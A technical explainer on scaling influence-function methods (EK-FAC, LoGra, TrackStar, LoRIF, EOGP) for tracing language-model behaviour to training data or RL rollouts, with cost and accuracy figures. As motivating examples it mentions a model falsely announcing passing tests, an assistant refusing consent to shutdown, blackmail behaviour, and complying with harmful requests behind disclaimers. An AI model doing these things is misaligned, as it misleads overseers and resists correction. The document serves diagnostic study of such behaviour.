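Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, timed several methods of computing influence on a language model with about 1.6 million parameters. Conjugate gradient, an iterative solver whose scores they used as the reference, took about 15 minutes to run one query against 500 training examples. EK-FAC took 70 minutes to fit and then 3.6 seconds per query, so it took less total time once there were five or more queries. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the reference, compared with 0.22 for plain dot products. LiSSA, the iterative method used in most earlier work on influence functions, took 75 minutes per query and had a correlation of 0.52.

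In exchange, EK-FAC has to keep two matrices of eigenvectors, with d² and p² entries, and one eigenvalue for each of the dp weights. The extra memory for a weight matrix is therefore

d² + p² + dp numbers

In many transformers, one of the two feed-forward matrices in each block has four times as many inputs as outputs. With d = 4p, the formula gives 16p² + p² + 4p² = 21p². The matrix has 4p² weights, so EK-FAC needs 21/4 = 5.25 times as much memory as the weights. The ratio is the same for the other feed-forward matrix, which has four times as many outputs as inputs. For a square matrix, such as those in a standard attention layer, d = p and the formula gives 3p², so EK-FAC needs three times as much memory as the weights.

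EK-FAC still needs far less storage than an exact curvature matrix would. A feed-forward matrix with 16,384 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 67 million weights, so its exact curvature matrix would have 67 million rows and 67 million columns, or 4.5 × 10¹⁵ entries. EK-FAC needs about 352 million entries for the same layer.

If two-thirds of the 52 billion parameters are in feed-forward layers, as in a standard design, EK-FAC has to store about 180 billion numbers for those layers. At two bytes each, they take up 364 GB, compared with 104 GB for the model's own weights. Grosse and colleagues therefore split each of this model's covariance matrices into two blocks and ignored correlations between them, halving the memory needed for the covariances. On the 810-million-parameter model, this kind of split changed the influence scores only slightly.

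### Why each batch of queries needs new training gradients

The training gradients do not depend on the query, so they could be computed once and reused, but they are too large to store practically. A gradient has one number per parameter, so at two bytes per number, an 8-billion-parameter model produces a 16 GB gradient for each training example. A billion tokens in sequences of 512 make about 1.95 million examples, whose gradients would fill 31 petabytes. Storing them would cost over $900 an hour at the price Choe and colleagues quote, about $0.03 per terabyte per hour.

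Grosse and colleagues add that loading such gradients from disk takes longer than computing them again. It is therefore more practical to keep the rescaled query gradients in memory, compute the training gradients in small groups, take their dot products with the query gradients, and then discard the training gradients. Any query added after this pass requires another pass through the training data.

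Even one pass over a large model's initial training data is too expensive to be practical. Grosse and colleagues note that computing gradients for the entire corpus would cost as much as the original training, which they put in the millions of dollars, and that the simple version of the method would repeat this computation for every query. A reinforcement-learning dataset of a billion tokens would be much less work to search.

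### Three economies and what they can miss

The researchers computed influence only through the feed-forward layers and treated the attention weights as fixed. This makes the curvature matrices and gradients smaller, and earlier studies had located much of a model's factual knowledge in those layers. But if a habit depends on which earlier tokens the model attends to, much of it may be stored in the attention weights. In the small model that Bao and colleagues tested, leaving out attention cut the time per query from 3.6 to 2.6 seconds and lowered the correlation with the reference from 0.61 to 0.52. The drop in correlation is modest for recalling text, but nobody knows how large it would be for a habit learned through tool use. Leaving out whole layers looks riskier, because Grosse and colleagues found that influence was spread about evenly across the network's layers, with the more abstract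 connections concentrated in the middle.

Computing gradients for fewer training examples also reduces the cost. For some queries, Grosse and colleagues calculated influence only for 10,000 candidates selected with TF-IDF, a text-search formula that gives higher scores to documents sharing rare words with the query. By the 6ND formula, 10,000 sequences of 512 tokens take about 3 A100 GPU-hours for the 52-billion-parameter model, at the 150 trillion operations per second used earlier. Ten million sequences take about 3,000 GPU-hours, or $12,000 at $4 an hour.

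The keyword filter can miss influential examples, and it makes results hard to compare between queries, because a difference may come from the model or just from the words the filter matched. Bao and colleagues instead choose candidates by the similarity of their embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning. This can find a paraphrase, but it would still miss a rollout on an unrelated topic from which the model learned the same habit.

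With reinforcement-learning data, a developer can choose candidate rollouts without matching text, because the training logs record each rollout's environment, reward and training step. If the model began to announce passing tests between two checkpoints, the rollouts from that interval are natural candidates, including those that never mention tests. This list could miss relevant rollouts if the behavior began to form earlier, when it was still too rare to measure.

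Finally, Grosse and colleagues reduced computation by using one pass over the training data for many queries. Full-size query gradients would quickly fill the GPU's memory, so they stored each layer's rescaled query gradient as the product of two thin matrices of rank 32. For a matrix of 16,384 by 4,096, this takes about 655,000 numbers instead of 67 million. The memory could then hold hundreds of queries, and each training gradient could be used for all of them. On the 52-billion-parameter model, compressed and uncompressed queries gave almost identical scores.

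This approximation probably loses the least of the three, at least for short queries. Before rescaling, the rank of a query gradient cannot exceed the number of tokens in the query, so the gradient for a single sentence compresses well. A query that covers thousands of tokens of agent behavior may need a higher rank. Sharing a pass also requires the developer to have all the questions ready at the start, which seldom happens in an investigation because one answer usually leads to the next question.

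### What the searches found

Without the text filter, Grosse and colleagues could search only part of the training corpus. To estimate how much would be enough, they fitted a curve to the highest influence scores and calculated how many random sequences they would have to search to find ten as influential as the filter's top ten. For most queries, this was about 5 million. They searched at least 10 million sequences, or about 5 billion tokens.

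The most influential training sequences changed with model size. One query was an assistant's reply that it did not consent to being shut down. For the 810-million-parameter model, the top sequences shared only words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply, and included a passage on the Anglican Church in colonial America. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence was a science-fiction scene in which astronauts are about to leave behind a spaceship's computer that seems lonely. A developer who runs the gradient search on a small stand-in model to save money may therefore get a different list of sequences, tied more closely to wording.

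The searches found influence spread across many sequences rather than a single responsible example. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 percent of sequences accounted for between 12 and 52 percent of the positive influence, depending on the query. Yet scores above 0.1 were rare, and in the eight queries whose scores the researchers plotted for the largest model, no sequence reached 1. A score of 1 would mean that adding one more copy of the sequence multiplies the probability of the whole reply by about 2.7. The replies were far too improbable for a few such examples to explain, so the model must have learned them from many sequences together. If an unwanted habit from reinforcement learning is spread as widely, removing the ten highest-scoring rollouts will hardly change it, and the useful result is the environment or type of task that recurs among the high-scoring rollouts.

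EK-FAC can also show which parts of a training example are influential, because the score is a sum over layers and tokens. For a rollout of many thousands of tokens, this could help a reader find the relevant passage. The breakdown is approximate, since the gradient at one token also reflects the text before and after it. Grosse and colleagues noticed that sequences whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens often looked irrelevant to the query. They marked these as probably spurious, but could not tell whether the method had failed or the influence was real.

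Anthropic checked its influence scores against the effect of further training that kept the model close to its current state, not against retraining without the examples. On the 810-million-parameter model, averaged over five queries, EK-FAC matched this effect about as well as LiSSA did, and both did better than plain dot products. Anthropic did not run this test on the larger models, so the evidence for their scores is mainly that the retrieved texts make sense.

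Applying influence functions to fine-tuning, the additional training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, raises a further problem. Many different sets of parameters can fit the fine-tuning data, and the set that training reaches depends on the optimizer and on everything the model learned before. Grosse and colleagues point out that influence functions do not model this dependence. Reinforcement learning has the same problem, in addition to its changing rollouts.

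Bao and colleagues traced the outputs of a fine-tuned model back to its initial training data. They fit EK-FAC separately to each training stage and assumed that fine-tuning changed the parameters only slightly. In the two pairs of models they checked, the change was at most 8 percent of the size of the original weights. In a test of finding the sentences behind a fact, the two-stage version did better than the ordinary one when damping was small. With large damping, both gave nearly the same results as plain dot products, because the damping term outweighed the curvature. A developer who suspects that a habit predates reinforcement learning, as Anthropic concluded about blackmail, would need a method of this kind. However, the quantitative test used a model of only 560 million parameters and supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning.

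### Later measurements of the cost

Grosse and colleagues describe costs mainly in relative terms, but Choe and colleagues measured EK-FAC on one A100 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. It processed 1,740 tokens per second when collecting the covariances and 419 when refitting the eigenvalues. The saved matrices took up 89 GB, five to six times the size of the model, which is about what the memory formula predicts. At these speeds, the fit takes about 8 A100 GPU-hours if 10 million tokens are enough, but a billion tokens would take over 800.

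Each second, the search itself processed 12.2 pairs of a query and a training example. From this, Choe and colleagues estimated that 256 queries over a billion tokens would take 11,300 A100 GPU-hours. At their price of $4 per GPU-hour, that is about $45,000, or $177 per query.

Most of this total comes from repeated passes over the data. The model and the full-size gradients left room on the GPU for only four queries at a time, so 256 queries required 64 passes, each taking about 178 A100 GPU-hours, or $710. If the developer compressed the query gradients to rank 32, all 256 would fit in roughly 40 GB and could be processed in one pass. Even if the additional dot products doubled the time of that pass, the search would take around 360 GPU-hours. The 11,300 GPU-hour figure is therefore a fair estimate for the version that Choe and colleagues ran, but not a lower limit for EK-FAC.

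Li and colleagues' measurements on GPT-2 small show a similar gap. On one H200, a newer Nvidia chip, EK-FAC took 7 hours to prepare and 20 hours per batch of queries, whereas LoGRA computed and saved a small set of projected gradients for the same data in about 16 minutes. Computing each training gradient once can therefore account for only a small part of the 20 hours. Li and colleagues attribute some of the preparation time to moving data between the CPU and the GPU, which may also have slowed the search.

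EK-FAC had the best accuracy in their comparison, with an LDS of 0.39. Choe and colleagues also found it slightly more accurate than LoGRA on small benchmarks. Neither comparison included rollouts or a model close to 52 billion parameters.

### When to compute the gradients again

Recomputation is still the better choice when a developer has a few queries and a short list of candidates. At the speed Choe and colleagues measured, four queries against 10,000 training examples of 512 tokens take about 55 minutes on one A100. Rollouts of 4,000 tokens would take roughly eight times as long, a little over seven hours. With 8 hours for the fit, the investigation would cost about $60. The developer would not have to process the other rollouts or keep terabytes of gradients for a checkpoint that the next training run will replace.

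Searching all the rollouts this way takes 178 GPU-hours, which makes sense only if the extra accuracy justifies it. It may, because the developer uses the ranking to choose which retraining experiments to run next. Testing a suspect environment with four replicates takes 472 A100 GPU-hours, at 118 per branch, so the search saves compute overall if the better ranking prevents even one ablation of the wrong environment.

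## A reusable gradient store for an 8-billion-parameter model

LoGra shrinks the training gradients enough to keep them on disk, so they don't have to be recomputed for every batch of queries. Choe and colleagues tested it on the same model and billion tokens for which they estimated that EK-FAC would take 11,300 A100 GPU-hours, so the compute the two methods need can be compared directly.

### Compressing the two factors of a gradient

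The usual way to compress a gradient is to multiply it by a matrix of random numbers, which turns billions of entries into a few thousand. Dot products between compressed gradients stay close, on average, to those between the originals. But the matrix needs a column for every parameter and a row for every number kept, so for 8 billion parameters and about 4,000 kept numbers, it has 32 trillion entries and takes up 128 TB.

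LoGra avoids this matrix by compressing the layer's inputs and its output gradients before multiplying them. For one token, each entry of the full gradient is one input times one output gradient.

Suppose a layer has inputs (1, 2, 3, 0) and output gradients (2, 1, 0, 1), so its full gradient has 16 entries. Adding up the inputs with the random signs +, −, +, + gives 1 − 2 + 3 + 0 = 2. Adding up the output gradients with the signs +, +, −, + gives 2 + 1 − 0 + 1 = 4. The compressed gradient is 2 × 4 = 8. Building all 16 entries, multiplying each by its two signs and adding them up also gives 8, but takes more work.

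In Llama 3, a feed-forward matrix with 4,096 inputs and 14,336 outputs has 58.7 million weights. Choe and colleagues compressed the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs to 64 numbers each, which leaves 64 × 64 = 4,096 gradient values per matrix. The two small matrices that do the compression have about 1.2 million entries together, and applying them adds about 2 percent to the computation in the layer's forward pass. For a whole 8-billion-parameter model, the researchers estimated that the compression matrices would take about 1 GB, compared with 128 TB for a single matrix that compresses the full gradient directly.

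A developer can add gradient compression to existing training code by placing three small layers beside each weight matrix. The first layer compresses the inputs, the middle one contains only zeros, and the last compresses the output gradients during the backward pass. The zeros keep the added layers from changing the model's output. The gradient of the middle layer is the compressed gradient, which standard software computes automatically.

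Compression to 4,096 numbers per weight matrix also reduces the curvature matrix to 4,096 rows and columns, so LoGra can compute and invert it directly, without the factored approximation that EK-FAC needs. Choe and colleagues believe this is one reason LoGra came close to EK-FAC's accuracy in their tests on small models.

The researchers' theoretical argument for compression is that damping already suppresses the contributions of flat directions, so dropping those directions should change little. They built a version of LoGra that keeps the steepest directions, and it did better than random compression on two image benchmarks but worse on GPT-2. For the large models they used random compression, which loses information from steep and flat directions alike, so their argument does not fully cover those runs.

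### When the store pays for itself

The index pass took 59 A100 GPU-hours. The saved gradients filled 3.5 TB, or about 1.8 MB instead of 16 GB for each of the 1.94 million training sequences. The A100 then scored 79,004 pairs of a query and a sequence per second, compared with 12.2 for EK-FAC, so scoring 256 queries against all the sequences takes about 1.75 hours.

Choe and colleagues describe this as an improvement of up to 6,500 times, but that ratio leaves out the index pass, which the table includes. The last column uses the earlier estimate of 360 GPU-hours for an EK-FAC search that compresses its queries and handles all 256 in one pass.

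| Batches of 256 queries | LoGra with index pass | EK-FAC as measured | EK-FAC with compressed queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 A100 GPU-hours | 11,300 | 360 |
| 10 | 77 | 113,000 | 3,600 |
| 100 | 234 | 1,130,000 | 36,000 |

LoGra's advantage over the measured version of EK-FAC grows from about 185 times with one batch to 1,500 times with ten and 4,800 times with a hundred. Its advantage over the improved version grows from 6 times to about 150 times.

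If the developer wants to search all the data, the store saves compute almost immediately. EK-FAC would take 178 GPU-hours for the first four queries alone, three times as long as LoGra's index pass. For a shortlist of 10,000 sequences, LoGra's index pass takes 18 minutes. Either method then needs little compute, and the reason to choose EK-FAC is its better accuracy.

Small batches of queries are inefficient because the program has to read all 3.5 TB of the store from disk, however many queries it runs. With four queries at a time, the speed fell to about 1,600 pairs per second, so searching the whole store took 81 minutes, compared with 105 minutes for 256 queries. At $4 an hour, a batch of 256 queries costs $7, or about 3 cents per query, while a single query run alone costs about $5. A developer who needs to see each answer before choosing the next question therefore pays little but waits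 over an hour each time, unless they split the store across several machines.

Storing the gradients costs about $2.50 a day at $0.03 per terabyte per hour. After about three months, storage has cost as much as the $240 index pass that produced them. A developer who expects no more questions can delete the store and rebuild it later if needed, as long as they keep the checkpoint and the rollouts.

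Choe and colleagues stopped at a billion tokens because they ran out of disk space, not compute. They judged that a petabyte would be enough for over 100 billion tokens. At the measured rate, 100 billion tokens would need 350 TB of storage and nearly 6,000 A100 GPU-hours, or about two months on the four A100s they had.

The store keeps one compressed gradient per rollout, so its size depends on the number of rollouts, not their length. A billion tokens split into 4,000-token rollouts would need about 0.45 TB instead of 3.5 TB. The index pass would take roughly the same time, but the saved gradient would no longer show which part of a long rollout mattered.

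### How good the answers were

The billion-token experiment measured speed but gave little evidence about accuracy. Choe and colleagues read the top-ranked texts and judged whether they resembled the model's output. When Llama 3 proposed a device for controlling dreams, the top text was an article on lucid dreaming. For Pythia-1.4B, a smaller and weaker model, many results looked irrelevant. One of its answers contained a garbled web address, and the top results included long strings of image links. The researchers suspect the address dominated the query's gradient, so a developer should remove such material from a query before searching.

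The researchers also had to assume that Llama 3's training data included the texts they searched, which came from a public web collection called OpenWebText. A developer who traces their own reinforcement-learning run does not need to make this assumption.

Plain influence scores often put texts with unusually large gradients at the top, whatever the query, as happened in Nautiyal's experiment with the nonsense word. Choe and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each score by a measure of the training example's influence on itself. But in reinforcement learning, a rollout's gradient is proportional to its advantage, so dividing by the gradient's size makes a strongly rewarded rollout count the same as a barely rewarded one. The developer should save the advantages separately and multiply them back in after the correction.

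### TrackStar: a store for 160 billion tokens

Chang and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the same two-sided compression to the complete training data of an 8-billion-parameter model. Their method, TrackStar, saved gradients for 365 million passages totaling 160 billion tokens. Each compressed gradient had 65,536 dimensions, and the store took up 87 TB. Accuracy on this model was still rising with the number of dimensions, but a larger store would not have fit in memory.

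Computing the gradients would take about 9,500 A100 GPU-hours, or $38,000, by the 4ND formula. If the program builds the full gradients first, it would take about 14,200 GPU-hours, or $57,000. Storage at the price above would add about $1,900 a month.

TrackStar differs from LoGra mainly in how it corrects the gradients. Before compression, it scales down the gradients of parameters that usually have large ones, using averages the optimizer already stores. It also computes the curvature matrix partly from the queries, which reduces the weight of features all the queries share, such as the wording of a question template. Finally, it scales every gradient to the same length.

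The researchers tested it on 5,415 factual statements, such as which country a college is in, and measured influence with the tail-patch score.

| Method | Tail-patch score (rise in probability, percentage points) | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 keyword search | 0.83 | 84.5% |
| TrackStar without equal lengths or the curvature matrix | 0.04 | 1.5% |
| TrackStar without the curvature matrix | 1.95 | 39.3% |
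| TrackStar | 2.11 | 51.5% |

Scaling the gradients to the same length made by far the largest difference. Without it, the search often returned long, irrelevant passages. In a smaller test on 19.6 million sentences, the variant that matches LoGra scored 0.85 and TrackStar scored 0.90, so TrackStar's extra corrections helped only slightly.

In the same test, TRAK, an earlier gradient method, did reasonably well at picking the right sentence from about 300 candidates. It scored 0.401 on a scale where 1 means that a correct sentence always came first. When it had to search all 19.6 million sentences, its score fell to 0.001. A method that finds a planted rollout among a few hundred might therefore fail among millions.

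Chang and colleagues also found fewer supporting passages for the most common facts. They suggest that the model learned these facts early, so their gradients were very small by the final checkpoint. A habit that reinforcement learning has made almost certain could be hard to trace for the same reason. The developer could instead index the rollouts at an earlier checkpoint, when the habit was still forming, but each additional checkpoint requires its own index pass and store.

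### Adding up scores by group

Even with these corrections, a single document's score may be mostly noise. In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) considered such scores too noisy to show which parts of the training data support a skill. They used TrackStar to study OLMo3-7B, a model whose training data is public, and averaged the scores within each of 576 categories of text. Each category paired one of 24 topics, such as literature or health, with one of 24 formats, such as tutorials or customer support.

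The researchers sampled 5.68 million documents, up to 10,000 from each category, because the largest category had over 100,000 times as many documents as the smallest. For each of four multiple-choice benchmarks, the score of a category k was

average score of k = (1/|D|) Σ (1/|Q|) Σ s(j, q)

where D is the set of sampled documents in the category, Q is the set of benchmark questions, and s(j, q) is the influence of document j on the correct answer to question q. The first sum runs over the documents and the second over the questions.

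Three of the benchmarks, which tested science reasoning, scientific knowledge and social-science knowledge, drew on similar categories, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.86. SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about everyday social situations, had correlations of at most 0.22 with the others. Its highest-scoring category was customer-support text about literature, which a researcher choosing likely sources by hand would probably have missed. This text was mostly short questions and answers of the kind found in book clubs.

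Averages matter even more for tracing a behavior to an environment, because a developer can repair, shrink or remove an environment but gains little from deleting one rollout. For example, rollouts from an environment that taught the model to announce passing tests might have an average score of 0.01 for that behavior, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A single score would be almost useless as evidence, but averaging over 10,000 independent rollouts would reduce the standard error to 0.002, making the effect of 0.01 clearly visible.

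Rollouts are not fully independent, though, because the model attempts each task several times. If the 10,000 rollouts are 16 attempts at each of 625 tasks, and attempts at the same task have nearly identical errors, the standard error is about 0.008 and the effect is no longer clear. Errors shared by the whole environment, for example because all its rollouts use an unusual format, do not average out at all.

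Weighting each rollout's gradient by its advantage reduces the effect of shared formats. Under GRPO, the advantages of all attempts at a task add up to zero, so whatever every attempt has in common largely cancels in the sum, leaving the direction in which the environment pushed the model. A developer who averaged the gradients of the rollouts' text without the advantages would learn only whether the environment contains text like the announcement, not whether the environment rewarded that text.

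The developer also has to choose between the average and the total. An average shows how strongly a typical rollout promotes a behavior, but removing an environment removes the effect of all its rollouts. In the OLMo study, customer-support text about literature had the highest average for SocialIQA but was one of the smallest categories. When Matlin and colleagues weighted the categories by token share, technical and tutorial text contributed the most. Likewise, an environment with a modest average could be the main cause of a habit if it supplied half of all rollouts.

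Group scores could also reduce storage. The average of many gradients' dot products with the same query equals the query's dot product with the average gradient, so a developer who only wants to compare environments could save one combined gradient per environment and policy update. With a hundred environments, a thousand updates and 1.8 MB per gradient, this would take 180 GB. The developer would have to choose the corrections before combining the gradients and could no longer look up individual rollouts, whose text is often needed to understand what the environment rewarded.

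Building the OLMo gradient store took far more compute than the formulas predict. Matlin and colleagues report 20,000 GPU-hours on H100 and H200 chips for 10.5 billion tokens, or about 146 tokens per second per chip. LoGra processed tokens 32 times as fast on the older A100. The OLMo team used 32-bit numbers and batches of only 1,024 tokens, which probably explains part of the gap.

The reported storage is surprisingly small, at about 44 GB. The stated settings keep 256 numbers for each of the model's 224 weight matrices, which would come to about 650 GB in total even at two bytes per number, so the reported figure is a poor basis for planning. The reuse did work as intended. Computing gradients for the questions took only 20 GPU-hours, and the team did the scoring on ordinary processors.

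### Unlearning as a cheaper check

Matlin and colleagues could not retrain OLMo without a category of its training data. Repeating its training on 6 trillion tokens once would take about 470,000 A100 GPU-hours by the 6ND formula. They instead used unlearning, which trains the finished model to assign lower probability to chosen documents while trying to preserve its other abilities. They stored the changes in a low-rank adapter.

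For each of the 24 topics, the team unlearned the 200 documents with the most influence on a benchmark and, in a separate run, random documents from the same topic. They repeated this with three seeds, for 72 pairs per benchmark. If the influence scores were right, the first run should have lowered the benchmark score more than the second. The project's page, *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026), gives the median differences:

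| Benchmark | Extra loss of accuracy from unlearning influential documents (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU STEM (scientific knowledge) | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge (science reasoning) | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The scores clearly passed the test only for SocialIQA. On ARC-Challenge, unlearning the random documents hurt performance slightly more than unlearning the influential ones, although neither had much effect.

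To test whether the categories were useful, Matlin and colleagues unlearned influential documents from the topic of the highest-scoring category and compared this with unlearning the most influential documents from any topic. Restricting the documents to one topic concentrated the damage more on the intended benchmark for SocialIQA, but less for the other three benchmarks. For both MMLU benchmarks, the top category was technical documentation about industry, and unlearning documents on that topic had little effect on either score. When the team tried three candidate topics and kept the best, the method also worked for MMLU STEM. A developer should likewise test several of the highest-scoring environments rather than assume the top one caused the behavior.

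*How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*, an article by Ai2, the nonprofit that develops OLMo, describes the experiment as a test of whether the model would get worse if the team deleted the influential data. Only retraining tests this directly, because a model that never saw those documents might have learned the same skill from others. Unlearning can damage the skill even when plenty of other documents would have taught it.

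Training the model to make documents less probable can also damage a skill that it did not learn from them. The team chose documents whose gradients pointed in a similar direction to those of the benchmark's correct answers. Making these documents less probable should then make the correct answers less probable too, at least for small changes to the model, whether or not the documents were in the training data. The test therefore mostly checks whether the gradient estimate still holds for larger changes, which is useful to know but is weaker evidence about where the skill came from.

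In reinforcement learning, unlearning also leaves out the new rollouts that an altered model would generate. Suppose a developer uses unlearning to make the rollouts from one programming environment less probable, and the model stops announcing that tests pass. If the model were retrained without that environment, it might still learn to make the same announcement in another environment that rewards it. Retraining would reveal this, whereas unlearning would wrongly suggest that removing the first environment is enough to prevent the behavior.

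Unlearning also saves less compute for reinforcement learning than for a model's initial training. The OLMo unlearning experiments took 6,000 H200 GPU-hours for at least 140 runs, or at most about 43 GPU-hours per run, including the benchmark tests. An H200 has about three times the rated speed of an A100, so a 43-hour run uses about as much compute as the 118 A100 GPU-hours estimated for a full branch of the 8-billion-parameter example. Unlearning would save compute in that example only if far fewer steps and tests were enough.

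## Compressed gradient stores for models of 32 and 70 billion parameters

Disk space and memory, not compute, limited the gradient stores that Choe, Chang and their colleagues built in 2024. Two methods from 2026, LoRIF and EOGP, store more detail about each gradient in fewer bytes. Researchers have run LoRIF on a 70-billion-parameter model and EOGP on a 32-billion-parameter model, both on supervised fine-tuning data rather than rollouts.

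### Two thin factors for each layer

LoRIF (low-rank influence functions) begins with LoGra's two-sided compression, which leaves one small matrix per layer for each training example. Li and colleagues then replace this matrix with a column and a row of numbers whose product comes close to it. For example, the matrix

[2 4 6; 1 2 3]

equals the column (2, 1) times the row (1, 2, 3), so five numbers are enough to rebuild all six. The saving grows with the size of the matrix, because the number of entries is the product of the two sides and the factors need only their sum. For real gradients the product is an approximation. It works fairly well because the contributions of an example's tokens are highly correlated.

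The largest layers of Apertus-70B, the biggest model in these tests, have dimensions of 43,008 and 8,192. If the compression shrinks each dimension by a factor of 64, a layer's gradient matrix has 672 × 128 = 86,016 entries, while its two factors have 672 + 128 = 800 in total. At two bytes per number, storing the factors takes 1.6 KB per example, compared with 172 KB for the matrix.

For their LoGra run, Li and colleagues shrank each side by a factor of 512, which leaves 84 × 16 = 1,344 entries for the same layer. A factor of 256 would have quadrupled the store to about 7.1 TiB, too large for their 7 TB drive. LoRIF keeps 40 percent fewer numbers for this layer than LoGra, but they describe a matrix with 64 times as many entries.

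A developer could also reduce the error by keeping several pairs of factors per gradient. On GPT-2, Li and colleagues gained more accuracy by using the space for a larger matrix, so they used one pair per gradient for both of their large models.

### Curvature along the leading directions only

The larger gradient matrix makes the curvature correction harder. For the layer above, the curvature matrix would have 86,016 rows and columns, or 7.4 billion entries, which take up about 30 GB at four bytes each. Li and colleagues avoid building this matrix by running an algorithm over the stored factors that finds the directions in which the training gradients are largest. They keep 512 of these directions per layer for Apertus-70B, which takes 44 million numbers, or 176 MB, for this layer.

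The calculation then uses the correct curvature along the leading directions and treats all the others as flat. In the earlier two-weight example of EK-FAC, the curvature was 16 along (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1), and the damping was 4. The full calculation divides the two components of the query gradient by 20 and 5. If we keep only the first direction, the divisors are 20 and 4. The first training example's score stays at 0.4 and the second's rises from 0.8 to 1.0, so the ranking stays the same. The error is small whenever the ignored curvature is small compared with the damping.

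On GPT-2, accuracy stopped improving well before the number of directions reached the size of the matrix, even though the leading tenth of the directions accounted for less than half of the gradients' total squared size. On Apertus-70B, the leading tenth accounted for 77 percent in the attention layers and 53 percent in the feed-forward layers, so the approximation should be at least as accurate on that model.

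### The run on Apertus-70B

Apertus is an open Swiss model with public training data. Li and colleagues indexed 3.8 million of its fine-tuning examples, each cut to 512 tokens, for at most 1.95 billion tokens in total. They searched the store with 1,000 questions and the model's own answers. They did the same for OLMo3-7B, with 2.2 million examples of up to 1,024 tokens.

| Model | Method | Store | Tail-patch score | Time for 1,000 queries | Preparation |
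|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | LoGra | 1,815 GiB | 0.18% | 18 minutes | 180 hours on two H200s |
| Apertus-70B | LoRIF, small store | 334 GiB | 0.26% | 4 minutes | 186 hours on two H200s |
| Apertus-70B | LoRIF, large store | 1,335 GiB | 0.39% | 14 minutes | 200 hours on two H200s |
| OLMo3-7B | LoGra | 1,639 GiB | 0.55% | 13 minutes | 68 hours on one H200 |
| OLMo3-7B | LoRIF, small store | 81 GiB | 0.50% | 36 seconds | 68 hours on one H200 |
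| OLMo3-7B | LoRIF, large store | 647 GiB | 0.99% | 8 minutes | 72 hours on one H200 |

On Apertus-70B, the small LoRIF store scored higher than LoGra while using less than a fifth of the space, and the large one scored more than twice as high as LoGra. Scores can't be compared between the two models, because the researchers tuned the learning rate by hand for each and took the test step on 48 examples for Apertus and 8 for OLMo.

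In a later revision of the paper, Li and colleagues had a Claude model rate how relevant the top-ranked training example was to each query. For Apertus-70B, it rated 41 percent of LoGra's top examples as completely irrelevant, compared with 16 percent of LoRIF's. Relevant examples are not necessarily influential, however. On OLMo3-7B, a search by similarity of internal representations found more relevant texts than LoGra did, but its tail-patch score was only 0.14 percent.

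The revision also describes a search, similar to a developer's investigation, for OLMo3-7B training examples that both gradient methods ranked first for many queries and that the similarity search missed. In one, a user asked for a discriminatory monologue set in an imagined future, and the assistant noted safety concerns, added a disclaimer and wrote the monologue anyway. This example ranked first for queries on sensitive subjects as different as the psychological effects of verbal abuse and a consumer-protection case. Li and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a general pattern of complying with requests while adding a disclaimer.

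If the researchers are right, a developer could correct the habit by rewriting a few such answers, but they did not retrain the model to test this. An example may also rank first for many unrelated queries only because its gradient is unusually large.

Li and colleagues note that they tested only fine-tuning data, not the much larger pretraining data. They also note that a gradient pass over all the data can take nearly as much compute as training did, because most models see each example only once or a few times.

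Cutting the examples to 512 tokens shortened the gradient pass, but a developer often can't do that with rollouts. The announcement that all tests passed comes at the end of a rollout, after thousands of tokens of work, so an index of the first 512 tokens would miss it. An index of the last 512 would include the announcement without the work it describes, and its gradients would differ from the ones that trained the model. If the 3.8 million examples were complete rollouts of 4,000 tokens, the pass would take almost eight times as long, or about two months on two H200s.

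### One bit per coordinate

In *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) ask which numbers are worth keeping when future queries are unknown. They split the curvature correction evenly between the training and query gradients, dividing each component of both by the square root of the curvature plus damping. The influence score is then the dot product of the two corrected gradients.

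Suppose the store can keep only a fixed number of coordinates, each a weighted sum of the gradient's entries. The researchers prove that principal component analysis (PCA) of the corrected training gradients gives the smallest error for the worst possible query, averaged over training examples. PCA finds the directions that capture as much of a set of vectors as possible.

Running PCA on gradients with billions of entries is impractical, so their method, EOGP, approximates it in three steps for each weight matrix.

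1. Project onto EK-FAC directions. EK-FAC supplies a set of weight directions and the curvature along each. EOGP keeps the 262,144 directions with the highest curvature, which by EK-FAC's estimate are also those in which the training gradients remain largest after the correction.
2. Refine the directions with PCA. The EK-FAC directions are only roughly right, because the method derives them from the layer's inputs and output gradients separately. Heo and colleagues compute the first-step coordinates for about 10,000 training conversations and use PCA to combine them into a smaller set of better directions, for instance 2,048.
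3. Keep only the signs. The store records one bit for each of the 2,048 coordinates, plus or minus, and one two-byte number for their average size.

Suppose a training example has the coordinates (3, −1, 2, −2). Their average size is 2, so the stored version amounts to (2, −2, 2, −2). The query keeps its full precision. For a query of (2, 1, 1, −1), the exact score is 9 and the stored version gives 6. Such errors partly cancel when there are many coordinates. On GPT-2, the one-bit scores had a median correlation of about 0.9 with scores from 16-bit coordinates.

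The same rounding works badly for LoGra, where the correlation was only 0.09 with random compression and 96 KB per example. Heo and colleagues suggest that the curvature correction makes EOGP's coordinates more similar in size, so replacing them all with an average loses less information.

For each example, one weight matrix takes 2,048/8 + 2 = 258 bytes. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 has 448 such matrices, so one example takes 115.6 KB. The example's full gradient would take 62.4 GB, about 540,000 times as much. With 256 directions instead of 2,048, one example takes 15.2 KB.

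### Retraining tests on GPT-2, and a weaker check on larger models

Heo and colleagues tested EOGP against retraining on GPT-2, where a full gradient takes 162 MB. They gave every method the same storage per example, at sizes from 12 to 1,536 KB, and measured the LDS on 100 random halves of the training data. EOGP had a higher LDS with 96 KB than LoGra, LoRIF or GraSS (another compression method) did with 1,536 KB. With 384 KB, it came close to uncompressed K-FAC, the older method that EK-FAC improves on.

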